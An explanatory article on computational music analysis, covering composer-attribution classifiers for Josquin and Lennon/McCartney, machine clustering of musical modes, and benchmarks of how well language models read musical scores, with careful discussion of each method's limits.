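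In all three tests, the classifiers also labelled as Josquin's more than half the movements of three poorly documented masses, *Di dadi*, *Mater patris* and *Ad fugam*. The motet *Fama malum* got the same label in two of the three tests. McKay and Cumming argue that these labels deserve attention because the classifiers seldom mistake another composer's music for Josquin's.

The reliability of a label also depends on how many of the doubtful works are really Josquin's. At the rates in the table, a movement labelled as Josquin's has about an 87% chance of being his if one in five poorly documented mass movements is genuine, but only about 35% if one in 50 is. The classifier can't determine which assumption is right, so a scholar has to judge that from the sources.

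Another problem is that several composers imitated Josquin, but the named composers in the comparison set were his contemporaries or from the previous generation. A mass by a younger imitator might resemble Josquin's music more than it resembles any music in that set, and the classifier would then probably attribute it to Josquin.

Some of the features that distinguish the core works may reflect the kind of piece as much as the composer. Unisons make up 4.5% of the intervals between voices in the core works and 3.0% in the comparison pieces. At least one voice rests 62% of the time in the core works, compared with 47% in the comparison pieces. But more than a quarter of the comparison pieces have fewer than four voices, and a composer writing for more voices has more chances to rest one.

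### Lennon or McCartney?

John Lennon and Paul McCartney shared the credit for all their Beatles songs, although one of them usually wrote most of each song. Lennon wrote the words to "In My Life", but the two disagreed about who wrote the music. McCartney said he had written all of it, while Lennon said McCartney had helped only with the bridge, the contrasting middle section.

Glickman, Brown and Song (2019), in *(A) Data in the Life*, trained a model on 70 songs or parts of songs from 1962 to 1966 with a single undisputed author, 39 by Lennon and 31 by McCartney. For each, they recorded whether 121 features were present, such as a certain chord, a change between two chords, or four melody notes in a row that rose, fell and rose again. They did not count how often a feature occurred, because that would give too much weight to repetition.

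The model, a form of logistic regression, gives each useful feature a coefficient and adds up the coefficients of the features present in a song. Positive coefficients favour McCartney and negative ones favour Lennon. A change between the chords ii and IV (D minor and F in C major) has a coefficient of 1.428, which multiplies the odds that McCartney wrote the song by e^1.428, or about 4.2. If the song's other features made both men equally likely to have written it, this change would raise McCartney's probability from 50% to about 81%. A change between I and vi (C and A minor) has a coefficient of −0.315, so it slightly favours Lennon.

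Glickman and colleagues tested the model by leaving out one song at a time and predicting its author from the other 69. It was right for 30 of Lennon's 39 songs and 23 of McCartney's 31, or 76% overall. Always answering "Lennon" would have scored 56%. Simonetta describes the 76% as the success rate for disputed songs, but it can only be measured on songs with a known author. The 76% may also be slightly too high, because Glickman and colleagues tried several other kinds of model first and had no separate songs for a final test.

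For "In My Life", the model gave an 18.9% probability that McCartney wrote the verse and a very uncertain 43.5% that he wrote the bridge. These estimates fit Lennon's account fairly well but are much less certain than the first announcement. In 2018, Smithsonian Magazine quoted Glickman as putting the probability that McCartney wrote the song at .018 and concluding that "McCartney misremembers." Harvard Gazette's *You say John, I say Paul. But what does stylometry say?* (2018) reported that mathematics seemed to have settled the dispute. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the published paper treats the verse and bridge separately, but odds of roughly four to one in Lennon's favor on the verse don't settle who wrote it.

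The model measures resemblance, and songwriters can imitate each other. Glickman and colleagues accept that McCartney could have written "In My Life" in Lennon's style, deliberately or not. The model attributed "The Word" to McCartney with near certainty, although both men described it as a collaboration and Lennon claimed most of it. The song's heavy use of the flat third, a blues note more typical of McCartney's songs, may explain the result.

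Here, too, the training data relied on documents, mainly a 1988 list of who wrote what, drawn from interviews with the two men. If either man wrongly claimed a song and the other never objected, the model would have learned from the error. The researchers also ignored who sang each song because they wanted to test musical style alone, though including the singer would probably have improved the predictions.

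### Thirteen thousand pieces

Counting is more clearly useful for questions that no one person could answer by reading. AIhub's *Machine learning helps retrace evolution of classical music* (2021) describes a study of modes by Daniel Harasim, Fabian Moss, Matthias Ramirez and Martin Rohrmeier. A mode is a set of notes with a characteristic centre, such as major or minor. The team analysed more than 13,000 pieces from the 15th to the 19th centuries.

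The researchers used unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for groups among the pieces without being told their modes. Among pieces centred on C, for instance, those that mostly use E would form one group and those that mostly use E flat another. The program can then estimate how many groups there are and how clearly they separate. They found four modes in the Renaissance and two, major and minor, in the Baroque. In late Romantic music, such as Liszt's, they found no clear separation.

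Harasim notes that historians already knew Renaissance composers used more than two modes. Close reading can show how one piece by Liszt blurs major and minor, but it can't measure how far the distinction had weakened across a whole period. The late Romantic result still needs interpretation, because a piece that moves between major and minor may look like a mixture when a program analyses it as a whole. Harasim wants to locate these shifts between major and minor within pieces. The computer compared the pieces, but people chose them, divided them into periods and decided that the groups corresponded to modes.

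McKay and Cumming used jSymbolic to investigate the origins of the Italian madrigal in scores from Florentine manuscripts of about 1520. Their program distinguished madrigals from motets 99.1% of the time, but from frottole and villotte, two lighter kinds of Italian song, only 64.6% of the time. They conclude from this difference that madrigals are closer in style to the lighter songs than to motets. But with only 27 madrigals and 19 lighter songs, always answering "madrigal" would be right 59% of the time. A larger collection might also make the two easier to separate.

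Stored features also make scores searchable. In SIMSSA DB, a prototype database, a scholar can search for pieces with, for example, few notes outside the scale and many passages where voices move in opposite directions. A wrong result only wastes her time, but she won't know which pieces the search missed.

### How well language models read scores

In *Musical Score Understanding Benchmark*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked language models 1,800 questions about 150 scores, from Bach to the early 20th century. The models received either a PDF of the printed pages or the music in ABC notation. With ABC, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 49.4%, ahead of ChatGPT-5 at 47.3%, while Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 scored 41 to 43%. With the PDF, Claude Opus 4 scored highest at 24.2%.

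| Questions about | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ABC | Claude Opus 4, PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Title, composer, key, tempo and similar facts | 65% | 25% |
| Notes and markings in particular bars | 56% | 22% |
| Chords and harmony | 39% | 30% |
| Texture and form | 38% | 19% |

Models often read the wrong bar. When asked which articulation a composer used in bar 7, for example, a model might describe the markings of another bar or invent some. Three language models graded the answers by majority vote and agreed with a human assessor 83% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

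Some smaller models do much better at recognising a style than at reading the notes. In *Can LLMs understand LilyPond?*, Spanio, Torabi and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, Phi-4, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Codestral-22B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, on LilyPond, a text format for scores that resembles computer code. The models chose the right composer from four options 50 to 89% of the time, but counted the bars correctly in at most 3% of scores. They tended to answer with common phrase lengths such as 16 or 32, whatever the score, and almost never located errors deliberately put into the music. The test allowed only very short answers with no working, which makes counting unusually hard. An ordinary program can count bars almost instantly.

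Models differ widely in how well they handle music outside the Western tradition. In *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation*, Kader, Sazzad and colleagues (2026) gave 33 models 504 multiple-choice questions on Hindustani and Bengali classical music, covering theory, history, and choosing the right continuation of a song in ABC notation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 85 to 90%, while most of the open models scored 23 to 40%, and guessing would give about 25%. Gemini's high score doesn't show that it can write in these traditions. When experts judged 20 generated pieces from each of nine models, even the best model matched the requested style in only about eight (40%). With so few pieces, its true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 60%.

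None of these benchmarks included the strongest models of late 2026, and many of the models tested were small even when they came out. Current models probably do better, especially if they can write and run a program to count bars. The results still help show which tasks need checking.

Converting an image of a score to text before asking a language model about it also helps. In *MuseAgent-1*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 answered 86.7% of written music theory questions correctly but only 66.1% of questions about images of scores. When they added software that reads the image bar by bar and converts it into ABC, a text notation, the combined system answered 74.1% of the image questions correctly.

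### Questions answered from computed analysis

*ScorePrompts* (Karystinaios and Widmer, 2026) goes further and does not give the language model the notation at all. A scholar uploads a score to the web demo as a MusicXML file, a standard format for notation. AnalysisGNN, the graph network for harmonic analysis, labels the chords, keys, cadences and sections, and other programs describe features such as texture. The software stores the results for each note, beat and bar and for the whole piece. A language model then turns them into descriptions at three levels of technical detail.

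Suppose the quartet scholar asks what changes in bars 14 to 18. A fixed set of rules, with no language model involved, picks out the bar numbers and any musical terms in her question. It retrieves the stored results for those bars and displays them with warnings about anything missing or contradictory. If the analysis of the whole bar gives G major and the analysis of single notes gives D major, she sees both and can click on notes in the score to check.

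ScorePrompts limits invented answers by using ordinary software to find the bar and by building the answer from results that the scholar can inspect. If the analysis found no cadence in bars 14 to 18, the rules have no cadence to put in the answer. A language model that reads a score directly has to find the bar, read the notes, work out the harmony and write the answer, and it can write a fluent sentence even if it failed to find the right bar.

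The system can still give wrong answers, because AnalysisGNN gets only about half of complete Roman numerals right on one large test collection. The written descriptions are riskier than the answers to questions, because the software checks that any bar a description mentions exists, but not that the sentence about it matches the stored results. Karystinaios and Widmer haven't yet tested the system with users, so it is unclear whether scholars would look at the evidence or just read the summary. The system covers only Western tonal music, so it would be a poor guide to a Josquin mass or a Bengali song.
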